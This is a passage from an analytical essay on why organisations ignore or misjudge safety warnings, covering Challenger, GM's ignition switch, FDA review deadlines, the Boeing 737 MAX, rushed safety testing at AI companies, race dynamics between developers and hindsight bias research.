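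In terms of the four levels of knowledge, people in the organisation knew about the hazard, but those with the final say did not. Mulloy and Reinartz are a harder case, because they had heard the engineers' full argument and in practice decided not to pass it on.

### Having to prove that it was unsafe

Before every earlier launch, Thiokol had to convince Marshall that its boosters were ready. Lund told the commission that he hadn't noticed the roles switch that evening. "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready," he said, and Thiokol couldn't prove it. Boisjoly recalled a colleague complaining that the engineers had to show beyond a shadow of a doubt that launching was unsafe.

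Nobody could have met that standard. Challenger's boosters had six joints of this kind, and even on the morning of the accident only one failed. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that a proof that the seals would fail would have been wrong, since five held. An engineer could have shown only that the risk was high.

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is thin, because the side that has to prove its case then loses. Thiokol's managers called the data inconclusive and recommended launching. Under the usual rule, inconclusive data would have been a reason to wait.

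The same thing happened the next morning with ice on the launch pad. Rockwell, which built the shuttle's orbiter, had never seen a launch with so much ice and could not predict where the pieces would fly. One of its vice presidents told NASA that Rockwell "cannot assure that it is safe to fly". A NASA engineering director did not take this as an objection, because Rockwell usually said "no-go" when it objected. The ice did not cause the accident, but the commission criticised both Rockwell's ambiguity and NASA's apparent demand for proof of danger.

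Marshall's managers reasonably objected to the 53°F limit, which marked the limit of flight experience, not a temperature at which anyone had shown the seals to fail. But Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative in Florida, understood that the motor was qualified only between 40°F and 90°F. He told Mulloy and Reinartz that he could see why they questioned 53°F, but not how they could accept a launch below 40°F. Mulloy replied that the 40°F limit applied to the average temperature of the fuel, which was 55°F. McDonald thought this absurd, because so much fuel would barely cool in several hours even at 100 below zero, whatever happened to the seals.

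### Whether anyone could have calculated the danger

Boisjoly had no number to offer, but the data to calculate one existed. That night the managers looked only at the flights with damaged rings, which had taken place at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F without an obvious pattern. The pattern became clear when the Rogers Commission included the flights without damage. All four flights at 63°F or below had damage in these joints, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would have been about one in 300.

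In 1989 the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley worked out what the earlier flights implied for a launch at 31°F, the joint temperature on the morning of the accident. They used records from 23 flights, since the boosters from one had sunk at sea. They fitted a standard curve known as a logistic regression, in which p is the probability of damage and t is the temperature of the joint:

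log(p / (1 − p)) = a + bt

The data determine a and b. A negative b means damage becomes more likely as the temperature falls. Since most damaged rings still sealed, the statisticians also had to estimate how often damage would lead to a catastrophic leak. They estimated that the probability of catastrophe at 31°F was at least 13%. Waiting until the joints reached 60°F would have reduced it to about 2%.

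These figures are less certain than they look. The coldest flight in the data was at 53°F, so the curve had to be extended 22 degrees below that, with no data to check it against. But the decision did not require an accurate figure. Even if the true risk at 31°F had been 5%, a short delay for warmer weather would have cut it by more than half. Warmer weather still would not have made the joint safe, because at a 2% risk NASA could expect to lose a shuttle about every fifty flights.

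The danger was knowable with methods that statisticians already had. It is less clear whether the engineers could reasonably have done the analysis in one evening. They had given themselves a few hours, divided the charts among several people and faxed them without reviewing them together. But a year had passed since the first cold flight, and plotting every flight against temperature would have taken only an afternoon.

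### A gamble or a mistake

After the Challenger accident, many people concluded that NASA's managers had understood the danger and put the schedule first. The shuttle programme depended on income from satellite launches, which gave them a reason to fly more often. They had heard the engineers object, and Mulloy had complained about waiting until April. The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at Marshall's urging "to accommodate a major customer". McDonald testified that Marshall had directed Thiokol to reassess its data, though Mulloy denied it.

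Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that the sociologist Diane Vaughan was looking for an organisation that had broken its own rules, but changed her mind when she read the original documents. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she argued that the launch was a disastrous mistake rather than misconduct. She called the process behind it the normalisation of deviance, the gradual acceptance of a known defect because it has not yet caused disaster.

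In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998), Vaughan summarised how this worked. When a flight came back with a damaged ring, the engineers treated the damage as a new risk. They looked for a local cause, ran tests, found a safety margin and declared the risk acceptable. They then judged the next damaged ring against the damage they had already accepted, not against the original design, which allowed for none. Each step seemed sensible, but together the steps greatly increased the damage the engineers would accept.

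Vaughan gave three reasons why nobody broke the pattern. The engineers and managers closest to the boosters had come to share a belief that the joint was acceptable. NASA's wider culture reinforced that belief, because people felt pressure to keep to the schedule, trusted numbers over intuition and took comfort from having followed procedure. The organisation's structure also hid the trend from people outside the booster team, who saw only what the team presented, as one of many reports on a machine with 60 million parts. She called this last effect structural secrecy, and it can occur without anyone deliberately withholding information.

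Good evidence supports Vaughan's account. The engineers who objected on the last night had helped to justify earlier flights, and McDonald had written the letter asking NASA to close the seal problem. Hardy offered to stop the launch if Thiokol held to its advice, which suggests he was not determined to fly. According to Vaughan, all but one of Thiokol's engineers left the call expecting more damage to the rings but not a catastrophe.

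Her claim that the managers broke no rules is weaker. Mulloy maintained that the problem with the rings was for his own level to handle and that he had resolved it. But Aldrich testified that the programme required managers to report critical problems upward, and the commission found the same requirement for launch constraints. Normalisation also explains the years before the accident better than the last night, because by then the engineers had stopped accepting the damage and had said so. They were overruled only under pressure from a customer and after the burden of proof was reversed, so that they had to show the launch was unsafe.

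The two readings call for different remedies. The threat of punishment may deter managers who weigh a known danger against a deadline, but it does little to deter people who believe they are doing their jobs properly. For the second group, Vaughan recommended regular visits by outside inspectors, who have not grown used to the defect. NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, seven years after her book was published, having again learned to accept repeated damage.

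### Why a lucky escape reassures people

Each shuttle flight that returned with a burnt O-ring was a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but by chance did not. Feynman compared flying again to Russian roulette, in which surviving one round doesn't make the next one safer. By the rule of three, 24 flights without a loss ruled out only loss rates above about 12%, and all 24 had launched in warmer weather than Challenger did on its last flight.

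In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) tested how people judge near-misses. In one experiment, participants assessed a manager who had skipped a safety check on a spacecraft to stay on schedule. Some read that the mission succeeded, some that it failed, and some that it escaped disaster only by luck. The manager's decisions were the same in every version, but they judged the lucky manager much as they judged the successful one.

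A second experiment tested whether near misses also change what people do. Participants had to decide whether to drive a simulated Mars rover on through dangerous weather. The Dillon and Tinsley supplement shows that everyone received the same data on failures, and that one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group was more willing to drive on. Dillon and Tinsley distinguish the risk people calculate from the risk they feel. In their explanation, the near misses made the danger feel smaller without changing the stated odds of failure, and people acted on the feeling.

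A game with a simulated rover is very different from a launch decision, but the effect also appears with more familiar dangers. Occupational Health & Safety's *Study Finds Disaster Near-Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* (2011) describes research in which both risk professionals and members of the public took fewer precautions against hurricanes and floods after a near miss. In one example, a house had survived only because of where the trees happened to stand.

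Near misses can make people more or less cautious, depending on how they interpret them. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people who see a near miss as a disaster that did not happen take more risks afterwards, while people who see it as a disaster that almost happened take more care. The wording of an incident report can therefore affect the next decision. Thiokol could accurately describe the same burnt joint as one in which the second ring had held or one in which the first ring had failed.

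### When nobody owns the problem

At Thiokol, the engineers understood the hazard and their managers overruled them. At General Motors (GM), people in different departments each knew part of a hazard for about a decade, but nobody combined what they knew. The company hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why, and he reported to its board in 2014.

In 2002 a GM engineer approved an ignition switch that turned more easily than the company's specification allowed. A heavy key ring or a knock from the driver's knee could turn it out of the "run" position while the car was moving. The engine then stalled and the airbags lost power, so they would not inflate in a crash.

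GM's engineers learned of the stalls early but classified them as a customer convenience issue, because a driver could still steer and brake, though with more effort. This label contributed much of the harm, because a safety defect would have required a recall, while a fix for an inconvenience had to justify its cost. Committees considered several fixes and rejected them. The engineers who dealt with the stalls did not connect them to the airbags, and the staff who investigated crashes in which airbags had failed to inflate did not at first know about the switch.

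In 2006 the GM engineer who had approved the ignition switch authorised a stronger one but kept the same part number. A Wisconsin state trooper suggested in a 2007 crash report that the ignition had slipped out of position and the airbags had not inflated. Investigators later noticed that the airbag failures stopped with newer cars, but could not work out why because the records showed no change to the switch. In 2013 an expert working for a dead woman's family took old and new switches apart and found the difference. GM began its recall in February 2014. It linked 13 deaths to the switch at the time, and a compensation fund later accepted claims for 124.

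Valukas found habits that kept GM employees from piecing together what they knew. Employees described the "GM nod", when everyone in a meeting agreed to a plan that nobody intended to carry out, and the "GM salute", arms crossed and fingers pointing at other people. Some took no notes at safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers did not want any. Training material advised staff to write "issue" instead of "problem", and "does not perform to design" instead of "defect". A bulletin to dealers about the switch avoided the word "stall", which made it harder for dealers to connect the bulletin to a customer's stalled car.

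Because GM had hired Valukas, his finding of no deliberate cover-up deserves some caution. But his account of scattered knowledge does not flatter the company, and it describes a problem that a better route for warnings would not have solved. For most of that decade, nobody at GM had a complete warning to send, whereas Boisjoly had one and needed someone to act on it. GM needed one person responsible for finding out why the airbags had failed, with the authority to keep the case open until the engineers who knew the switch had answered.

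## How deadlines change safety decisions

On the night before Challenger's last flight, Mulloy complained that Thiokol's temperature limit might make NASA wait until April. Nobody can say how much the launch schedule influenced him, because we can't know what he would have done without it. Most single accidents leave the same doubt. Drug approvals offer better evidence, because regulators make hundreds of similar decisions, some close to a deadline and some not, and each drug's later history gives some idea of how good the decision was.

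### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Until 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no binding deadline for reviewing a new drug. Congress then let the agency charge drug companies fees, and set deadlines in return. The FDA had to review nine out of ten drugs on time, which meant within six months for "priority" drugs, those that improve significantly on existing treatments, and within twelve months for the rest. Congress cut the twelve months to ten in 1997. Tens of millions of dollars in fees depended on meeting the target. Once a drug had missed its deadline, finishing its review no longer helped the agency meet the target, so the agency had less reason to hurry.

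*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), by Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn, compared drugs approved in the last two months before the review deadline with those approved at any other time, among drugs submitted since January 1993. The odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high for the drugs approved just before the deadline. Withdrawals are rare, so this estimate was very uncertain, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 27.8. The odds of a new "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label, were 4.4 times as high for the same group.

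Three FDA officials disputed the data and the result in the same journal. Carpenter's team corrected errors in its data but stood by its conclusion. Four years later, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) repeated the analysis on a longer series of drugs.

The deadlines changed the timing of the FDA's decisions. A priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth, and by the eighth month its chances had fallen to about a twelfth of that peak. There was no such peak before 1992. When Congress shortened the deadline for ordinary drugs, their peak moved from the twelfth month to the tenth.

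The safety results were again in the same direction. Among 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007, those approved in the last two months before the deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a new black-box warning and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. They also had more safety alerts. Companies were somewhat more likely to stop selling some forms of these drugs, but that difference could have been due to chance.

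The drugs that the FDA approved at the deadline were not chosen at random, so they may have differed from the others to begin with. Reviewers might approve the easy drugs early and leave the doubtful ones until last, which would make the deadline drugs turn out worse even if nobody had rushed. Carpenter and colleagues adjusted for the disease, the drug's novelty, its priority status and its maker's experience, and still found that the deadline drugs turned out worse.

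The timing of approvals also counts against the explanation that reviewers simply left the hardest drugs until last. Under the ten-month deadline, the FDA approved no ordinary drugs in the eighth or ninth month, so most of the drugs in the comparison probably won approval after the deadline. If the explanation were right, those late drugs should have caused the most trouble. Some of them had probably gone back to their makers for more work, which is one thing extra time allows.

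### Approvals before holidays and month-ends

A legal deadline starts running when a company submits its drug, so how the drug reaches that deadline may depend on how difficult it is to review. Calendar dates offer another way to test the effect of deadlines. In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021) found that approvals surge in December, at the end of each month and before national holidays, although no rule requires it.

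Across the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea, 18.6% of drug approvals came in December, more than twice the average for other months. The FDA counts its yearly output to the end of September, so an official quota would have produced a surge in September instead. Approvals also rose in the week before Thanksgiving only in the United States, and before the Lunar New Year only in Asia. Cohen and colleagues think officials were trying to finish pending work before holidays and the end of the year.

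Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reported adverse effects than other drugs approved for the same disease in the same year. With those controls, the European estimate is statistically significant and the American one falls just short. For drugs approved at the end of a month, only the American estimate is significant. The December excess was larger in years when regulators left more approvals until then, as one would expect if they were rushing.

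Cohen and colleagues also checked two other explanations. December's drugs were no more novel in their chemistry or in how they worked, which suggests that regulators were not saving their hardest cases for that month. American drugs due for a decision in December also did not have more problems, as they should have if companies were submitting risky drugs at a time of year that would bring them up for review in a busy December.

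The evidence has weaknesses. A popular drug gets more reports because more people take it, and Cohen and colleagues could adjust for that only in the United States. They also cite the FDA officials' letter and a later study as evidence against Carpenter's original result. Officials also choose which files to finish before Thanksgiving, so the drugs approved then may differ from others, even though the holiday has nothing to do with a drug's chemistry.

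The studies provide strong evidence that deadlines change when officials decide, and reasonable evidence that hurried decisions are worse. They can't show that patients would be better off without deadlines. Cohen and colleagues estimated that rushed reviews cause 1,400 to 9,000 deaths a year, but they could not count the patients helped by earlier approval.

Both teams suggest how a deadline could lower the quality of decisions without anyone intending it. Everyone can see a missed deadline at once, whereas the harm from a hasty approval may take years to appear. Regulators also have to settle a drug's dose and warnings, and Carpenter and colleagues suspect that this late work suffers most when time runs short.

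### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. Democratic majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated for 18 months and collected an estimated 600,000 pages of records. The committee's report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), blames Boeing's engineering and management, as well as weak oversight by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator.

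Boeing was under heavy pressure to match rival Airbus's new A320neo. It updated the 737, a 1960s design, and aimed to let pilots of the previous version fly the new one without simulator training, which would save airlines money. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required that training.

The new engines were larger and sat in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on one of two sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor gave a false reading, the software could push the aircraft into a dive while the pilots tried to pull it up.

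People at Boeing came across parts of this hazard years before the first crash. Some of them were "authorized representatives", Boeing employees who checked designs on the FAA's behalf.

| Year | What someone at Boeing found or proposed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | In a simulator, a test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation of MCAS and called the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumed four seconds. | Boeing recorded this in at least six internal documents but has found no record of telling the FAA |
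| 2013 | An engineer proposed a calculated airspeed that pilots could compare with the measured one | Managers refused because of the cost, and because it might have led to simulator training |
| 2015 | An authorized representative asked whether a single faulty sensor could trigger MCAS | Boeing delivered the aircraft with MCAS relying on one sensor |
| 2016 | An authorized representative asked whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly | Boeing did not deal with the concern properly, and the representative did not tell the FAA |

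Boeing's aim of avoiding simulator training also affected how it described the software. In June 2013, employees agreed to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". In March 2016, Boeing's managers approved a more powerful version of MCAS, and hours later the company asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the change. The committee could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

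The committee also describes schedule pressure. Senior managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room, which the head of the programme called an "excitement generator". Boeing cut 2,000 hours from one kind of electronics testing to save money. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the authorized representatives who replied said they had felt undue pressure. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a supervisor at the factory, warned that the rush to build aircraft was damaging quality and asked for a meeting about safety. Boeing then increased production. But the committee traced the crashes to MCAS and false sensor readings, not to the factory work that worried Pierson.

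The evidence that commercial goals affected the design of the MAX is therefore stronger than the evidence that haste did. Boeing would have wanted to avoid simulator training even with another year to finish the aircraft. But this goal worked much as a deadline does, because every safety feature that might require training had an immediate commercial cost, while the harm from leaving it out remained hypothetical.

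### Why the aircraft kept flying after the first crash

On 28 October 2018, a newly fitted refurbished sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX gave false readings, which caused MCAS to push the nose down. A third pilot riding in the cockpit told the crew which switches would stop it, but the captain's report did not mention the switches. The next morning a different crew took off in the same aircraft, counteracted MCAS more than 20 times and crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

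The FAA quickly issued an emergency order reminding pilots how to handle this kind of failure. In early December it estimated that if Boeing never fixed MCAS and the order was the only protection, the fleet would have more than 15 further fatal crashes over its 30-year life, or about one every two years, killing over 2,900 people.

The FAA expected Boeing to have a fix by July 2019, and a rough calculation shows why officials might have thought they could wait. The FAA's figures of 15 crashes among 4,800 aircraft, each flying for 30 years, work out to one crash per 9,600 years of flying by a single aircraft. Fewer than 400 MAX aircraft were in service before the second crash, so at that rate the chance of one crashing within eight months would have been less than 3%.

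That low figure depended on the FAA's assumption that only one pilot in 100 would fail to respond correctly. If one in ten would fail, the same calculation gives a chance of about one in four. There was good reason to doubt the assumption. False readings had set off MCAS on two flights in a row. One crew had needed help from a third pilot, and the other had died. Boeing also knew that its own test pilot had failed in the simulator.

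Ali Bahrami, the FAA's top safety official, told the committee's staff that the agency relied on pilots as part of the aircraft's design. He also said he was not familiar with the details of the crash estimate. The committee never found out which senior officials had known of it. As at NASA in 1986, the agency had a warning, but it is unclear whether its most senior officials ever saw it.

The FAA's new head, Steve Dickson, first told Congress that the agency hadn't known the root cause of the Lion Air crash at that time, but later wrote that it had known a faulty sensor had triggered MCAS. Reviews by Boeing and the FAA found that Boeing had broken no rules, so officials had no violation to act on.

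The promise of a quick repair probably made grounding the 737 MAX seem less necessary. In late November 2018, a Boeing official told American Airlines pilots that the fix might take about six weeks. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more of the aircraft between the two crashes. On 10 March 2019, false sensor readings set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and the crash killed 157 people. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

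### Columbia

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) reported that NASA had committed to launching a key part of the International Space Station on 19 February 2004. Managers received a screen saver that counted down to that date. In October 2002, a piece of insulating foam broke off a shuttle's fuel tank and struck one of its boosters. NASA let two more flights go ahead before it had solved the problem. On the second, in January 2003, foam broke a hole in Columbia's wing, and seven astronauts died as the shuttle was returning to Earth.

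The board concluded that the launch date had influenced many decisions in the months before the flight. But it wrote only that the date may have subtly affected how managers handled the two foam strikes. Investigators usually can't establish much more than that from one accident, even with emails and witnesses.

### Testing time at AI companies

AI companies also set launch dates before they have their test results. The release of GPT-4o in 2024 was the first big test of OpenAI's new procedure for assessing catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons. A *Washington Post* article republished by the Sun Journal reported that the company squeezed these tests into a single week to meet a launch date in May. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began. Three people familiar with the matter said that some safety staff had felt pressed to hurry, and one of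 the three said, "We basically failed at the process."

OpenAI told the newspaper that it "didn't cut corners", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the testing team, speaking anonymously on the company's behalf, said a week had been enough for the tests but admitted that the timing had been "squeezed". The team had rehearsed for several weeks and booked human testers in advance. Company leaders had agreed in April to release an earlier, already tested version if the new one showed anything alarming.

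That fallback was a sensible precaution because it would have let OpenAI act on a bad result without cancelling the launch. It would have helped less with a puzzling result, since the company's safety advisers had little time to study the findings. The employees expected the model to pass, and nothing in the article suggests that the short schedule hid a dangerous ability. They complained that the launch date had determined how much time the tests would get.

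In its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI describes giving outside testers access to versions of the model for several months before release. This need not conflict with the newspaper's account, since testers can spend months with unfinished versions while the formal tests of the final one take a week. Testing earlier versions can uncover many hazards, but it can't show what the last round of training changed.

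The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that testing times had become even shorter. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), eight people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days for their assessments. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the report, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's updated rules for assessing dangerous abilities.

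The six months for GPT-4 may include work that the single week for GPT-4o leaves out, so these figures don't show that OpenAI now tests 26 times less. Computers can also run tests in a day that once took people weeks. A short schedule mostly removes the time to respond to a result, and as with the drug labels, the careful work at the end is the easiest to lose. A tester who sees something odd on Thursday can't invent a new kind of test, run it and persuade a manager to act on the result before a Friday launch.

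Delaney and colleagues noted that the gap between first internal use and release was shrinking, but at least one release was delayed in 2026. In August, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI was delaying its Astra model while it strengthened its security. The announcement followed the Hugging Face break-in and came a day after a US senator wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic with questions about their security. OpenAI therefore delayed the release after an incident rather than because of a test result.

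No study of AI yet matches those on medicines. Researchers would need the testing times for many releases and a reliable count of the harm that followed each one, and companies publish neither in a consistent form. For now, the argument that short schedules make AI less safe rests on evidence from other industries, employees' accounts, and a theory about competition.

### Why each competitor cuts precautions

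*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race between teams to build the first very powerful AI. In the model, precautions slow a team down, and the chance of disaster depends on how careful the winner was. An invented example with two equally skilled companies shows how the problem arises.

Each company can be careful or hasty. A hasty company always beats a careful one, and if both make the same choice, each has an equal chance of winning. A careful winner never causes a disaster, while a hasty winner causes one 20% of the time. A company gets 1 if it wins safely, 0.2 if its rival wins safely, and 0 if either causes a disaster. The table gives the average result for the company making the choice.

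| This company's choice | Rival is careful | Rival is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.60 | 0.16 |
| Hasty | 0.80 | 0.48 |

Rushing raises a company's result from 0.60 to 0.80 if its rival is careful, and from 0.16 to 0.48 if its rival also rushes. Each company does better by rushing whatever the other does, so both rush and get 0.48, though both would have preferred the 0.60 they could have had if both had been careful. This can happen even when neither company is reckless or mistaken about the danger.

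The result depends heavily on how much the companies mind losing. If each company valued a rival's safe win at 0.8 instead of 0.2, two careful companies would get 0.90 each, and a company that dropped its precautions while the other stayed careful would get only 0.80. Each would then stay careful as long as it trusted the other to do the same. In the full model, teams vary in skill and can choose any level of precaution. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that the danger can increase with more teams, with more hostility between them and, more surprisingly, when teams know how far ahead or behind the others are.

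Critics of this kind of model can answer that real companies risk more than losing a race. Injured people sue, customers leave, and a company with a reputation for accidents struggles to sell to hospitals and banks. The invented example can include these losses as a penalty on the company that causes a disaster. If the penalty is larger than the value of winning, a company no longer gains by rushing when its rival is careful. The penalty must be more than 3.2 times the value of winning to make care the better choice even against a hasty rival. Customers who prefer a well-tested product also encourage care, because a careful company can then come second and still do good business.

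These pressures are real, but they would have to influence the people who set the schedule before any harm occurs. Boeing sold to airlines that cared a great deal about safety, and it had an enormous amount to lose from a crash. The MAX was still grounded 18 months after its second crash. But during development, simulator training was a definite expense to weigh against the uncertain cost of a crash. After the first test flight in 2016, more than two years before the Lion Air crash, Boeing gave the aircraft's chief engineer restricted stock options to thank him for keeping to the schedule.

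## How hindsight distorts the judgement that a harm was knowable

The people who investigated Challenger, GM's ignition switch and the 737 MAX read the old memos knowing what had happened later, unlike the engineers and managers who first read them. Psychologists have tried to measure how much knowing the outcome affects people's judgement, and their results suggest that "the signs were there" is weaker evidence than it sounds that a harm was knowable.

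### What people think they would have known

Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge an event as more predictable once one knows the outcome. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of the original paper, describes the classic experiments from 1975. Students in Israel read a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group learned nothing about how the event ended. Four other groups each read an extra sentence presenting a different ending as true, so most of the endings were false. Everyone then used the facts in the account to estimate how likely each ending had been.

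In one version, students who did not know the ending gave the British a 34% chance of victory, while students who had read that the British won gave them 57%. Fischhoff made 24 comparisons of this kind, and knowing the ending raised the average estimate in every one, by 10.8 percentage points overall.

The ending also changed which facts seemed to matter. The account mentioned that British officers had learned caution only after some sharp defeats. Students who believed the British had won rated this fact's relevance at 5.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.1 for students who believed the Gurkhas had won. Similarly, one line in an engineer's memo can look much more important after a crash than it did among the other lines beforehand.

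Fischhoff then asked new students to answer as if they did not know the ending. Their estimates were still 9.2 points higher than those of people who didn't know it. Others tried to guess what uninformed students had answered, and guessed 8.7 points too high. An investigator faces much the same task when working out what Thiokol's managers should have seen.

Hindsight also distorts people's memory of their own predictions. In a related study, people estimated the probabilities of various outcomes of President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union, and later tried to recall their estimates. When they believed an outcome had happened, they remembered giving it a higher probability than they actually had. A witness who says "I knew it would fail" may therefore be honestly mistaken about what they expected.

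Attempts to repeat the second experiment, in which students tried to ignore the ending, have had mixed results. Chen and colleagues, in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021), found a clear effect among 890 people. The average gap was 0.60 standard deviations, so roughly 73% of those who knew an ending would rate it more likely than the typical uninformed person did, where 50% would mean no effect. Seda and colleagues, in *Hindsight Bias* (2025), found no reliable difference among 431 Brazilians. Their pooled comparisons gave a gap of 0.12 standard deviations, which corresponds to about 55%.

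FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one successful replication and two failed ones. The results of the two failures are worded almost identically, and the studies may share data. Rubin quotes a 2026 paper by Blank and colleagues concluding that researchers had overestimated how general the bias is. Hindsight bias has appeared in many settings, but its size varies too much to correct a judgement by subtracting a fixed amount, such as ten points.

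### The same flood, before and after

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested whether hindsight could make a reasonable decision seem negligent. They had 76 Stanford students listen to a half-hour recording, with slides, about a new drawbridge in Duluth. In winter, when no boats used the river, ice or debris could jam under the bridge and cause a flood. An operator to raise the bridge would cost $100,000 a winter, and a flood would do $1 million of damage, so the operator was worth hiring only if the chance of a preventable flood was above 10% a year.

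Twenty-five students played a planning committee deciding whether to hire the operator. The other 51 played jurors, who heard practically the same testimony but also learned that the city had not hired anyone, that a loose barge had jammed under the bridge, and that the flood had damaged a bakery. The judge told the jurors to consider only what the city could have known when it decided.

Only 24% of the committee members would have hired the operator, but 57% of the jurors found the city liable for not doing so.

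The gap alone doesn't show which group was wrong. Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge that people may underestimate dangers that have not yet materialised, in which case the committee was too relaxed. The testimony gives the committee some support, because the river had reached dangerous levels in only five of the previous 60 years, or about 8%, and a flood also needed something to block the bridge. But the bridge was new, so the old records could not show how often ice might jam under it.

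Unlike real jurors, the students also judged alone instead of deliberating, and nobody told them that the bakery had to prove its case. Kamin and Rachlinski accept that the missing burden-of-proof instruction may have exaggerated the effect.

About half the jurors heard an extra instruction to think of all the ways events might have turned out differently. It made almost no difference. Of the jurors who heard it, 56% found the city liable, compared with 58% of the rest. Kamin and Rachlinski suggest that the jurors may not have done what the judge asked. In the experiments where this technique had worked, people had to state reasons why events might have turned out differently, or list facts that pointed to another outcome.

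In *I Knew It All Along* (2022), Conklin calls one instruction to jurors promising. But Fischhoff concludes in *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) that warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect, and that helping them reconstruct how things looked at the time might work better.

### Judging a decision by how it turned out

Even someone who knows exactly how large a risk was may judge the decision by its result. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to +3 (clearly correct). In one case, a doctor went ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but killed 8% of patients. The decision scored 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died.

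The students knew the 8% figure in both versions, so they learned nothing new about the risk from the death. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated the experiment with 692 people and again found the effect. The effect also helps to explain Dillon and Tinsley's result with the lucky manager.

Outcomes can still be useful evidence. Baron and Hershey point out that an outsider often doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, and that a bad result is then a reasonable ground for suspicion, especially if the decision-maker has a motive to hide something. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, criticizes courts for having no systematic way to decide when an outcome should count as evidence.

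An accident can be strong evidence that a system was dangerous all along without showing that its developer could have known this before release. Suppose that a bad system fails a thousand times as often as a good one, and that a developer has reason to be 90% sure that its system is good. If the system fails on its first use, the developer should become 99% sure that it is bad. But its 90% confidence the day before was still reasonable.

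### Five hundred warnings

Suppose the staff of a large company raise 500 similar warnings in a year, and five of them precede serious harm. An investigator who starts from the accidents will find a warning before every one, while a manager reviewing all the warnings will find that harm followed only 1% of them.

Both figures are correct. The 100% is the share of harms that someone had warned of, which is useful for judging how well the staff notice hazards. But when a warning arrived, the manager had to judge how likely harm was to follow, and that likelihood was 1%.

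Bayes' theorem connects the two. Suppose the company made 10,000 decisions that year, of which 500 drew a warning and five led to harm. With H for harm and W for a warning,

P(H | W) = P(W | H) × P(H) / P(W) = 1 × 0.0005 / 0.05 = 0.01

These warnings were good predictors of harm. Harm was twenty times as common after a warning as among all decisions, and none of the 9,500 decisions without a warning led to harm. If the staff had attached a warning to all 10,000 decisions, every accident would still have had one, but the warnings would have been useless for predicting harm. An investigator who looks only at accidents can't distinguish between these two cases.

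Turner found that unheeded warnings preceded every disaster he studied, but because he studied only disasters, his finding can't show how often similar warnings were followed by no disaster. The decision to look only at flights with O-ring damage on the night before the Challenger launch had a similar weakness. In *Hindsight bias*, Fischhoff credits the historian Roberta Wohlstetter with showing how people blamed the navy's commander at Pearl Harbor for missing signals that, before the attack, had been hard to pick out from irrelevant information.

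The 1% figure can also mislead, because a warning can be correct even if no harm follows. Someone may have acted on it and prevented the harm, or the company may have been lucky. If 95 of the 495 warnings without harm had led staff to repair a dangerous fault, then 100 of the 500 warnings, or 20%, would have been correct.

The average also doesn't show that some kinds of warning are more often followed by harm than others. Suppose 20 of the 500 warnings named a specific failure and included test results, and four of the five accidents followed one of those. Harm then followed 20% of the detailed warnings and about 0.2% of the others. Boisjoly's warnings about the O-rings were of the detailed kind.

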